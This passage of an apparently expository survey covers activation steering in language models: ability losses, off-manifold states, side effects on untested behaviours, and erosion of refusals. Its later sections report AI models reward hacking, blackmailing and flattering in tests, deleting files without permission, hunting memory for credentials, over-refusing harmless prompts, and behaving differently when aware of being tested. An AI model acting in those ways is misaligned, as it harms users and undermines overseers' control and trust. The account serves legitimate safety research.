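Because the loss grows with the square of the steering strength, doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the loss, and halving it removes about three quarters of it. Any nonzero strength, positive or negative, does some harm. This follows partly from the proof's assumption that the unsteered model has learned its training data perfectly, so any change can only make its predictions worse. But the researchers found the same U-shaped curve around zero in eleven real models, tested on a million tokens of web text.

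The benefits follow a different curve. As steering strength increases, the probability that an answer contains the target concept usually rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Most individual words related to the concept become more likely up to some strength, then less likely as a few words take over. When a model was steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". At the extreme, the added vector is so much larger than the original one that almost nothing of the original remains after rescaling, and the model's output no longer depends on the prompt.

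In the theory, the steering strength at which a word's probability peaks varies with the context, which fits the Eiffel Tower model's different responses to two prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that best expresses the concept without losing more than a fixed amount of quality. An operator still has to decide how to measure quality, and the published studies show that the result depends heavily on that choice.

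### Losses on standard tests

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported early measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet. The company steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology at nine strengths from −20 to 20. It tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on accuracy for any feature. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at some settings the model became unusable.

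Anthropic's researchers were surprised that one range of steering strengths suited all 29 features. This may be partly because the features all came from the same SAE. They estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question and described the method as noisy. If the loss of ability grows with the square of the steering strength, noise would hide the small losses at low strengths. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with the proof that steering at any strength reduces general ability.

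Steering within the range still caused changes outside the target. Anthropic also ran two tests covering 11 types of social bias. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily activate in contexts involving age. Two other features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias in all nine categories of one test, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without reducing accuracy on that test.

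O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found much larger losses in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. They wanted the model to refuse harmful requests more often. To find a suitable feature, they asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, noted which features were active while it refused, and tested those by turning them up. They then clamped the best one at 10, as a compromise, or at 12, for maximum safety. The harmful and harmless prompts in the table come from WildGuard, a test that includes disguised requests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

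| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The last increase in steering strength, from 10 to 12, was a very poor tradeoff. It raised correct refusals by about 5 percentage points but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the GSM8K score by 34. An operator who tested only harmful prompts would have chosen 12.

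The steered model got more exam questions wrong, in mathematics as well as in subjects with grim content, and on MMLU it chose answer C far more often than any other. The researchers found no refusals that could explain the lower scores. The SAE's imperfect copy of the activations did not cause the drop, because the researchers added back the part that the SAE had missed before passing the result to the next layer.

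O'Brien and colleagues found the same problem when they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead of refusal. Accuracy could fall even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. When they repeated the refusal experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

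*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a commercial tool that took a plain-language request, such as to be funny, and generated examples with and without that behaviour. The tool then picked SAE features that distinguished the two sets of examples and set a strength for each feature. The researchers tried 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, using Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the models to reason in writing before choosing an answer, and had GPT-4o mini grade the writing for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

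| Model and measure | No steering | Behaviour requested in the prompt | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% |
| 8B: coherence, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 8B: behaviour, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% |
| 70B: coherence, out of 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 70B: behaviour, out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

The paper's abstract reports drops relative to prompting, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%. Compared with the unsteered models, Auto Steer lowered scores by about 18 percentage points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt did not lower scores, though it also changed the behaviour less.

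The averages conceal large differences between behaviours. On the 8B model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, close to normal. Steering towards an educational style reduced it to 24.7%, about what random guessing among four options would achieve. Some of this drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it never stated a choice in the required format. They report that such answers were mostly incoherent.

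### Whether to blame the tool or the strength

The behaviours themselves do not explain the losses, because requesting them in the prompt did no harm. The remaining possible causes are the features that Auto Steer selected, the strengths it gave them, and steering itself. Sprejer and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because they tested only the default strength, which they chose because it was what a customer would get. They say that a lower setting might have preserved more ability.

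Steering strength probably explains much of the loss. In Phi-3 Mini, a modest change in the clamp increased the loss on MMLU from ten points to 33, with the same feature and method. An automatic tool might overshoot in the same way for some behaviours and not for others. But Auto Steer raised the 8B model's behaviour score by only about half a point out of five on average. A weaker setting would have reduced the loss, but it might also have left little of the effect the customer wanted.

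How much coherence a model loses also depends on the direction used to steer it. In experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, directions taken from the output vocabulary could get the intended topic into about half of the answers while coherence stayed close to normal. Other methods lost more coherence at the same success rate. Prompting still did better than all of the steering methods on simple topics.

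The trade-off also appears when a model's weights are changed instead. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared steering vectors with two kinds of weight change in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One was LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and the other retrained part of a layer. They multiplied each change by a range of factors and measured "preference", such as whether a restaurant review is positive, separately from "utility", whether the text is a readable restaurant review. With all three methods, stronger changes increased preference, while utility was highest near a factor of zero and fell on either side.

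So the trade-off occurs beyond Auto Steer, but the size of the losses measured with Auto Steer may be specific to that tool and should not be generalized to all steering. Auto Steer was part of an API that Goodfire has since deprecated. There is also little evidence about today's largest models, since the only large commercial model in these tests is Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024. The 70B Llama lost less ability than the 8B one, which could mean that bigger models tolerate steering better, or only that the default strength was milder for the 70B model.

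### Internal states that the model does not reach by itself

The usual explanation for the lost ability is that steering puts the model into states that training did not prepare it for. Without steering, every vector in the residual stream results from the model's input text, and later layers have learned to process vectors of that kind. If steering produces a vector unlike any of them, the later layers still compute something, but training has not shaped them to produce a sensible result from it. Researchers often call the region where ordinary states lie the activation manifold, and describe strong steering as pushing the model off it.

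Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a strict version of the first half of this explanation. Only finitely many prompts exist up to a given length, so ordinary prompts reach only isolated points in a continuous activation space. They showed that adding a steering vector almost surely produces a state that matches none of those points. Even a vector designed to reach another prompt's state would almost surely miss at the next token. They also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three open models and found none.

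The proof does not show how much ability steering removes, because it applies to any ordinary steering vector, however weak, including those that do no noticeable damage. A steered state does not have to match one produced by a prompt exactly to preserve most of the model's ability, because a state very close to an ordinary one should work almost as well. The loss of ability depends on how far steering moves the model from its ordinary states, and in which direction.

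Xu and colleagues assume that later layers become less reliable as a state moves away from the ordinary region. The curves they derive from this assumption for preference and utility fit their measurements well. This makes their account plausible, but other explanations could produce similar curves. Reducing the distance and checking whether the text improves gives better evidence. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* did this with a second model trained on ordinary activations. After each steering step, the second model moved the steered activations back towards the ordinary region in a way meant to keep their meaning. In a base version of Llama 8B, this gave more fluent text for the same amount of the target concept.

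*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a similar benefit from simpler safeguards, such as a cap that stops steering from pushing a feature beyond its natural range. Without safeguards, the steered state can drift further away as steering gets stronger or as the change accumulates over many tokens, and the text becomes repetitive. A short test could miss the drift that accumulates over many tokens.

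Most operators would steer by adding a fixed vector, which moves the model's internal state in a straight line, but the model's ordinary states may not lie along one. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the states for the seven days form a loop, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where no day lies. The researchers fitted a curved path through the ordinary states and steered along it. The outputs changed in a smooth order and resembled natural ones more closely than those from straight-line steering.

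### Effects through normally unused pathways

An unnatural state can also do harm without ruining the text. Steering may produce exactly the desired answer through a part of the model that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. Given an input x, it computes h = (x, 0, x) and then the output

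y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. It comes entirely from the third unit, because the first has no influence on the output and the second, which could influence it, is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and someone adds the vector (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, just as if the input had been 5. The added vector changes the output only because it switches on the second unit. The network itself never uses this direction to produce its output, even though the direction looks like its representation of the input, since activity along it rises with x and pushing along it changes the output as expected.

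The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it had to name Mary as the recipient. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one block of neurons that seemed to carry the order of the names. Replacing the activity along that direction with activity from a sentence with the names reversed cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Replacing the entire block's activity, including the activity along that direction, increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore, its effect fell to 13.5%, much as the example with three units would suggest.

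They consider the residual stream, where most steering takes place, less prone to this illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the residual stream direction they accepted as genuine had a larger effect than replacing the whole state. It also cites a reply by Wu and colleagues (2024), who argue that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful. An operator who only wants a different answer might agree, since the customer receives the same answer whichever pathway produced it. But a dormant pathway may have other effects, and the model's ordinary behaviour provides no evidence about them.

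Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how this can happen with the standard way of making a steering vector. In their example, a state of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The circuit answers A if the outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each answer has two ordinary states. The researchers subtract the average B state from the average A state and add the resulting vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to both B states.

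| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second ordinary A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First ordinary B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second ordinary B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

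After steering, both B states give the answer A, so a test that counted answers would record two successes. In the first state, steering works entirely through unit 3, which none of the ordinary states activates. In the second, it works through unit 1, which one of the ordinary A states also uses.

Grant and colleagues then extend the circuit so that unit 3 and a signal from the context both contribute to a third answer, C. When the signal is weak, the first steered state still gives A. When the signal is 0.8, that state gives C, although the same signal would not produce C without steering. They call this a dormant behavioural change because the intervention looks harmless in some contexts but changes the answer in others.

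The circuit is artificial, and it doesn't show how often language models behave this way. But Grant and colleagues found that common methods, including SAE reconstructions and vectors made from averages, move real models away from their ordinary states. They stress that much of this movement can be harmless, such as when later layers ignore it. Keeping the movement small reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway with a change no larger than the difference between two natural states. Finding every dormant change would mean testing every context, which is impossible. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers measure how far an intervention moves the model from its ordinary states and test whether its effect changes with context.

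## Side effects on behaviours that were not tested

Steering can change behaviours that nobody measured, even when the model still writes fluently and keeps its exam scores. An operator who steers a model towards shorter answers will check their length and probably their accuracy, but few would check whether the model has also become less likely to express uncertainty or to request confirmation before deleting a file. Experiments in 2026 showed that such changes are common, even with feature directions that had passed a causal test.

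### Why one direction moves many behaviours

The later layers of a model process the whole residual stream vector, so a change made for one purpose enters everything those layers compute. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a simple approximation for how far any other feature should move. Let g be the sensitivity direction of a feature in a later layer, meaning the direction in which a small change to h would raise that feature fastest. The length of g tells us how fast. If an operator adds the feature direction v with strength a, then

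change in the later feature ≈ a · (g·v)

The dot product g·v measures the overlap between the two directions. If they are perpendicular, the later feature does not change. Otherwise, it rises when the overlap is positive and falls when it is negative, and doubling the steering strength doubles the change.

Suppose the operator wants concise answers and uses v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) with a strength of 4, as in the earlier example. The table shows four later features with invented sensitivities.

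| Later feature | Sensitivity direction g | Overlap g·v | Change at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | +4 |
| Worked examples | (−0.5, −0.5, 0) | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| Safety warnings | (−0.5, 0, 0.9) | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Politeness | (0.8, −0.6, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

Steering lowers the feature for safety warnings by 1.2, even though that feature depends mostly on the third number, which steering doesn't change. An operator who measured only conciseness and politeness would find no side effects.

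The formula works only for small changes, because g depends on the current state h. A different prompt produces a different h and therefore a different g, so the same direction may suppress warnings in one conversation and have no effect on them in another. Duan uses the approximation as a reason to expect certain side effects and experiments to check whether they occur.

Some overlap between feature directions is probably unavoidable. The residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 5,376 dimensions, so at most 5,376 directions in it can be at right angles to one another. Many interpretability researchers think models represent far more features than they have dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition. If they are right, many feature directions must overlap.

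The overlaps are also uneven because features cluster, so a push towards a cluster disturbs many of them at once, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. They define collateral damage as the average squared change in the activation's alignment with features other than the intended one. Suppose a model has ten such features, each of length one, with nine along one axis and one along a perpendicular axis. A push of length one causes damage of 0.9 along the crowded axis and 0.1 along the other. In Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, this measure closely tracked the loss of accuracy on six benchmarks.

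Their remedy, COAST, considers all activations with the original length and the desired alignment with the feature direction, and picks the one with the least expected damage, which it estimates from activations recorded on ordinary text. At the same rate of steering success, accuracy was up to 20% better than with plain addition. But the estimate gives most weight to directions that are often and strongly active in ordinary text. Warnings that two medicines don't mix are rare, so by default COAST would do little to protect them. Operators can give such a feature extra weight, but only if they think of it.

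### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Ong, Sim and colleagues made the broadest measurement of these side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026). They listed 67 behaviours that matter to people who deploy assistants, including thoroughness, empathy, humour, writing tests for code and strictness about borderline requests. They then steered three open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B) towards one behaviour at a time and scored every answer on all 67.

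For each behaviour, the researchers computed a direction from about 50 pairs of prompts, using the difference in average activations between the two sides of the pairs. They then checked whether steering along that direction significantly moved the behaviour's score the intended way. Directions for 52, 52 and 47 behaviours passed this check in the three models, and the researchers counted side effects only for those.

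Next, they looked for the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text still passed two automatic fluency checks. For each of 96 prompts, they sampled four answers at each of five strengths in that range. The prompts came in six sets, such as coding problems, upset customers and borderline-harmful requests, because steering can visibly change a behaviour only on prompts that might elicit it. Steering 67 behaviours this way produced about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored nearly all the behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

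The size of a side effect is the change in score across the full range of steering strengths, estimated by fitting a straight line to each prompt's scores. An operator who turns a direction up from zero covers only half of that range and should expect about half the change. Ong and colleagues counted an effect only if it passed a statistical test designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the effects counted.

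| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered behaviours | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a side effect | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | about 22 | about 32 | about 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Most of these effects are small. A user might never notice a change of a fifth of a point, but would easily notice the largest changes. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards adding security protections to code raised "initiative", or volunteering things the user did not ask for, by 0.92 points, and steering towards clearer explanations of policy raised it by 1.09. The number of side effects also varied widely. Steering initiative itself affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected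 nine.

Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control was small, but it suggests that the side effects come from directions that carry meaning rather than from any disturbance to the model. Comparing a steering vector with a random one supports a claim about the target behaviour, but it gives no assurance about side effects, because random vectors have almost none.

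### One pattern behind many of the effects

About 64% of the variation in the side effects lay along a single axis, from terse to elaborate. Directions that pushed a model toward the elaborate end produced more initiative, more examples and more step-by-step teaching, while those that pushed it toward the terse end produced punchier copy and answers limited to what the user asked. Many directions with quite different names therefore had partly the same effect of changing how much the model said.

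The axis remained after Ong and colleagues corrected the scores for answer length, which explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. This suggests that the axis was not just a result of the judge giving higher marks to longer answers. The list of behaviours also did not merely repeat one behaviour under many names. In answers from the unsteered models, the largest shared pattern accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

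The terse–elaborate axis is an easy first place for an operator to look for side effects. Someone who steers for a friendlier tone, for example, should check early on whether the model has become wordier or dropped its examples. A model that passes this check may still have many side effects, because roughly half of the individual effects kept most of their size when the researchers subtracted the main pattern. In the two Gemma models, most of the effect on safety behaviours lay outside the main pattern, whereas in Qwen much of it lay along the terse–elaborate axis.

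The scores call for some caution because the judge agreed less closely with a human rater than with another language model. On the answers that a second judge from another model family rescored, the rank correlation between the two judges was 0.93. One of the researchers also rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. The researcher's and the judge's rankings met the team's own standard for agreement on four of the 15, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. The counts in the table are therefore best read as changes that a language model can detect. They are good evidence that side effects are widespread, but weaker evidence of how much any one of them would matter to a user.

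### Why the similarity of two directions is a poor guide

Measuring thousands of effects takes a lot of work, so researchers have often computed the cosine similarity between two directions instead. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers reason that if the direction for humour is nearly perpendicular to the one for honesty, steering for humour should not affect honesty.

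This shortcut gives a single number for each pair of behaviours, because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A. But steering towards A often affects B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, between 18% and 26% had opposite signs like this. Ong and colleagues found 39 such pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 95 in Gemma 3 12B and 53 in Qwen, and nearly all held up when retested on halves of the prompts.

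Duan's approximation shows how this can happen. Each behaviour has a direction v that an operator adds and a sensitivity g that determines how the behaviour responds to other changes, and v and g can differ. Suppose that in two dimensions, thoroughness has v = (1, 0) and g = (1, −1), while uncertainty has v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 1).

| Operator adds | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosed |
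|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness direction (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Uncertainty direction (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | +1.4 |

The thoroughness and uncertainty directions each raise their own behaviour, so both would pass a causal test. Their cosine similarity is 0.6, which suggests that each should also raise the other's behaviour. The thoroughness direction does raise uncertainty, but the uncertainty direction lowers thoroughness. Any other symmetric similarity score would also get one of these effects wrong, because it would predict the same sign for both.

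In the real models, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held back for testing. The best of several refined versions explained 23%. The best version differed between models, so an operator would have to measure the side effects before knowing which version predicted them best.

The shortcut is unreliable for safety, where it is most tempting. An operator who finds that a new direction has little similarity to the model's refusal direction cannot conclude that steering with it will leave refusals intact. Ong and colleagues compared this similarity with the measured effect on refusal for about 50 directions in each model. If the check were useful, the correlations would be clearly positive. They were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the upper ends of their uncertainty ranges did not exceed 0.19. A positive relationship remains possible, but it would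 be too weak to rely on.

Low similarity between a steering direction and the refusal direction is weak evidence that steering will leave refusal intact, because the effect depends on how refusal responds to movement along the steering direction. Suppose the refusal direction is (0, 1) and an operator steers along (1, 0), so the similarity is zero. If refusal's sensitivity to the two coordinates is (−0.5, 1), each unit of steering still lowers refusal by 0.5. In practice, steering along directions that look harmless does weaken refusals, sometimes severely.

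### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues replaced the similarity check with a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs no steered answers:

1. Collect ordinary answers from the model, between about 1,300 and 2,000 of them, and have the judge score each one on every behaviour.
2. Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at another layer four or five layers later.
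3. For each behaviour, train a linear probe r on the later activations to predict the judge's score.
4. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
5. Multiply the steering direction v by W, which estimates what remains of the push when it reaches the later layer, and compute its overlap with each probe.

The forecast for each behaviour is therefore

forecast = (Wv)·r

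A positive number means steering is predicted to strengthen the behaviour, and a negative number means it is predicted to weaken it. The further the number is from zero, the more likely the behaviour is to change. This is a practical form of Duan's approximation that uses W and r together in place of the unknown sensitivity g. Because v and r come from different procedures, the forecast for A's effect on B can differ from the forecast for B's effect on A.

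The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured effects they had held back. For the 10% of effects that it predicted would be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68% of the time in Gemma 3 4B, 78% in Gemma 3 12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time.

These figures overstate the forecast's advantage over cosine similarity. On the effects that cosine similarity marked as largest, cosine similarity got the direction right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the differences from the forecast's accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance. Most pairs of behaviours affect each other in the same direction, so a symmetric score can often be right. The forecast was clearly better at ranking all the side effects of a new steering direction. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was between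 0.35 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The forecast also covers behaviours that have a probe but no working steering direction.

As a warning system, the method misses many large effects. The tenth of effects that it marked as largest contained only about a fifth of those that were actually in the largest tenth, although it got the direction right for at least 90% of the ones it caught. An operator who checked half of all the pairs would catch between 62% and 69% of the large effects.

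Some behaviours move easily whatever an operator steers, and ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity predicted the size of side effects better than the forecast did. The affected behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variation in size, compared with at most 15% for the steered behaviour. When the researchers listed the five behaviours most likely to move, 42–54% of those chosen by average sensitivity showed large effects, compared with 25–34% of those chosen by the forecast. But someone must first steer the model in many ways to learn which behaviours are sensitive. A company that plans to steer one model repeatedly could do this once, always test the sensitive behaviours, and use the forecast to guess which way each will move.

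### Screening features before choosing one

An operator with an SAE may find several features that produce the intended change, and some will disturb other behaviours less than others. Duan tried to identify these in advance, studying 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) with existing SAEs for each.

Duan first measured how cleanly each feature steers by adding its direction at strength 1 to the last token of short Wikipedia passages and recording stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the change in next-token scores points the same way across passages. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the token scores. Without that division, a feature could look clean just because it did very little.

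The predictors are statistics that can be computed without steering. They include how crowded a feature's direction is by similar directions, which other features are active at the same time, and how strongly the direction would change the token scores if it went straight to the model's output. Duan fitted a regression on some of the features to relate these statistics to stability and collateral, then used it to rank features left out of the fit. The final step was to steer on new passages with 25 to 32 features from each end of the ranking.

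| Setting | Strongest single predictor | Stability: predicted clean / messy | Collateral: predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Crowding | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | Direct effect on token scores | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (no clear difference) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Length of the vector that detects the feature | 0.174 / 0.214 (no clear difference) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
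| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on token scores | 0.220 / 0.212 (no clear difference) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

GPT-2 Small, the oldest of the models, was the only one in which the screening both raised stability and reduced collateral. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model most relevant to current use, features that the regression predicted to be clean caused about a quarter less collateral, but their effects were no more stable. The gain in Gemma was about 4%, and may partly reflect a small difference in how strongly the two groups of features affected the output.

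Operators cannot apply a rule such as "avoid crowded directions" across models, because the useful predictors of side effects changed with the model and its SAE. Even within Llama 3.1 8B, switching to SAEs with four times as many features made the benefit of screening less stable, although the statistics still predicted side effects. An operator would have to repeat the measurements for each new combination of model and SAE.

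Duan's collateral score also measures shifts in other features, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Twenty features could shift by 0.06 without changing the answer, while a shift in one feature could remove an important warning. Screening by this score can help an operator choose which candidates to test first, but a low score cannot replace the tests.

### What a list of behaviours leaves out

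Both methods can predict changes only in things that somebody chose to measure. Ong and colleagues needed a written scoring guide and a probe for every behaviour they forecast. Their 67 behaviours do not include social bias, so their method would not have predicted the rise in age bias that Anthropic found when it amplified a gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Even a behaviour on the list may not get a usable forecast. For their main evaluation, the researchers kept only behaviours that the probes could reliably recognise, which left 42, 37 and 46 of the 67. Because the probes learn from ordinary answers, they may also misread the unusual activations that steering produces. Even when the researchers ran the steering and gave the probes the real change in activations, the predictions improved only modestly, and most of the remaining error came from the probes.

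By one measure, the side effects reduced to about five shared patterns, compared with 23 to 26 for randomly shuffled data. If new behaviours follow the same few patterns, measuring a well-chosen sample of behaviours might reveal much of what happens to the rest. This seems plausible for style, but less so for rare and serious behaviours, which may not appear at all in 96 prompts. The safety effects in the Gemma models also mostly lay outside the largest pattern.

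### Evidence from frontier models

All the forecasting experiments used models of 12 billion parameters or fewer. The evidence from much larger models consists of individual experiments by Anthropic on its own systems, but some of those experiments involved more serious behaviour than wordiness.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories. Steering with these directions changed the tone of the text and also how often the model committed blackmail in test scenarios, flattered users or reward hacked (cheated to satisfy the measure of success on a task). The Decoder reports that steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking and steering towards "calm"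 reduced it. In some cases the desperate steering left no emotional trace in the text, so a reviewer would have found the model's reasoning methodical even while it was cheating.

Despite that result, adding the calm direction may be unsafe, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic collected transcripts of its own staff's coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. It cut each transcript just before the destructive step, steered the model and let it continue.

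Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and reduced destructive tool calls. Steering towards traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" also reduced these calls. Without steering, activity along the positive-emotion directions was also higher on average before destructive steps than before comparable harmless ones.

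Anthropic found the effect of positive emotions somewhat unexpected. It suspects that they push the model to act immediately, while negative emotions push it to stop and think, which gives it more chance to consider the risk. A company that made its coding assistant sound more relaxed could also make it delete more files, and a test of tone would not reveal this. The experiment used an earlier version of Mythos Preview in which such actions were more common, so the effect may be smaller in the released model.

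The two findings are compatible because they concern different behaviours, cheating on a task and deleting files, and different models. But they show that nobody can label a direction safe in general. Ong and colleagues included pausing before an irreversible action in their list, but their six prompt sets were not long coding sessions with real tools, where Anthropic found the problem.

The same system card describes a case where a linear forecast would fail. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. Turning down a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search, and the model worked on the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also suppressed the search, but the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the unwanted action more likely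 and stronger amplification made it less likely. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong, and that the second has more influence at high strength. An operator who tested only a high strength might think that amplifying the feature made the model safer, then lower the strength to preserve fluency and get more of the behaviour they meant to prevent.

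Even steering that researchers use to improve their tests can have side effects. Developers sometimes suppress a model's internal representation of being tested to find out whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, this modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, steering against the model's awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks.

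When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less useful to people building rival frontier models, without telling them. According to the original system card, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the possible methods included changing the prompt, steering vectors and a light form of fine-tuning. This is the closest a large provider has come to publicly describing steering as part of a commercial service. Anthropic estimated that the plan would affect about 0.03% of traffic and expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the intended loss of effectiveness. It did not specify which method it would use for a given request.

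If the safeguard used steering, that expectation would need strong evidence, because steering along a typical validated direction in the small open models changed more than 20 other behaviours. Restricting the change to a tiny share of requests would limit how many people experienced the side effects, but hiding it would make those people less likely to recognise and report them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company decided to make the safeguard visible after criticism. The revised system card describes blocking such requests or passing them to a Claude Opus model and notifying the user, which does not require predicting what else a steering vector would change.

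## How steering for harmless purposes weakens refusals

Chat models learn during training to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Steering can weaken these refusals even when the operator wants something unrelated, such as tidier output. In experiments published in 2026, steering directions that worked well for their intended purpose also made open models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

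### The safety margin

A harmful request's safety margin is how far it lies, inside the model, from the point at which the model would answer it. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, describe the idea with a simple score. They found that a linear classifier reading a model's activations could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy across the layers. Suppose the model refuses whenever such a score is above a threshold t. If w is the classifier's direction and h the residual stream vector, then

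margin = w·h − t

As with other side effects, steering along v with strength a changes the refusal margin by a·(w·v). If w·v is negative, steering brings the model closer to answering every request, whatever v was meant to do.

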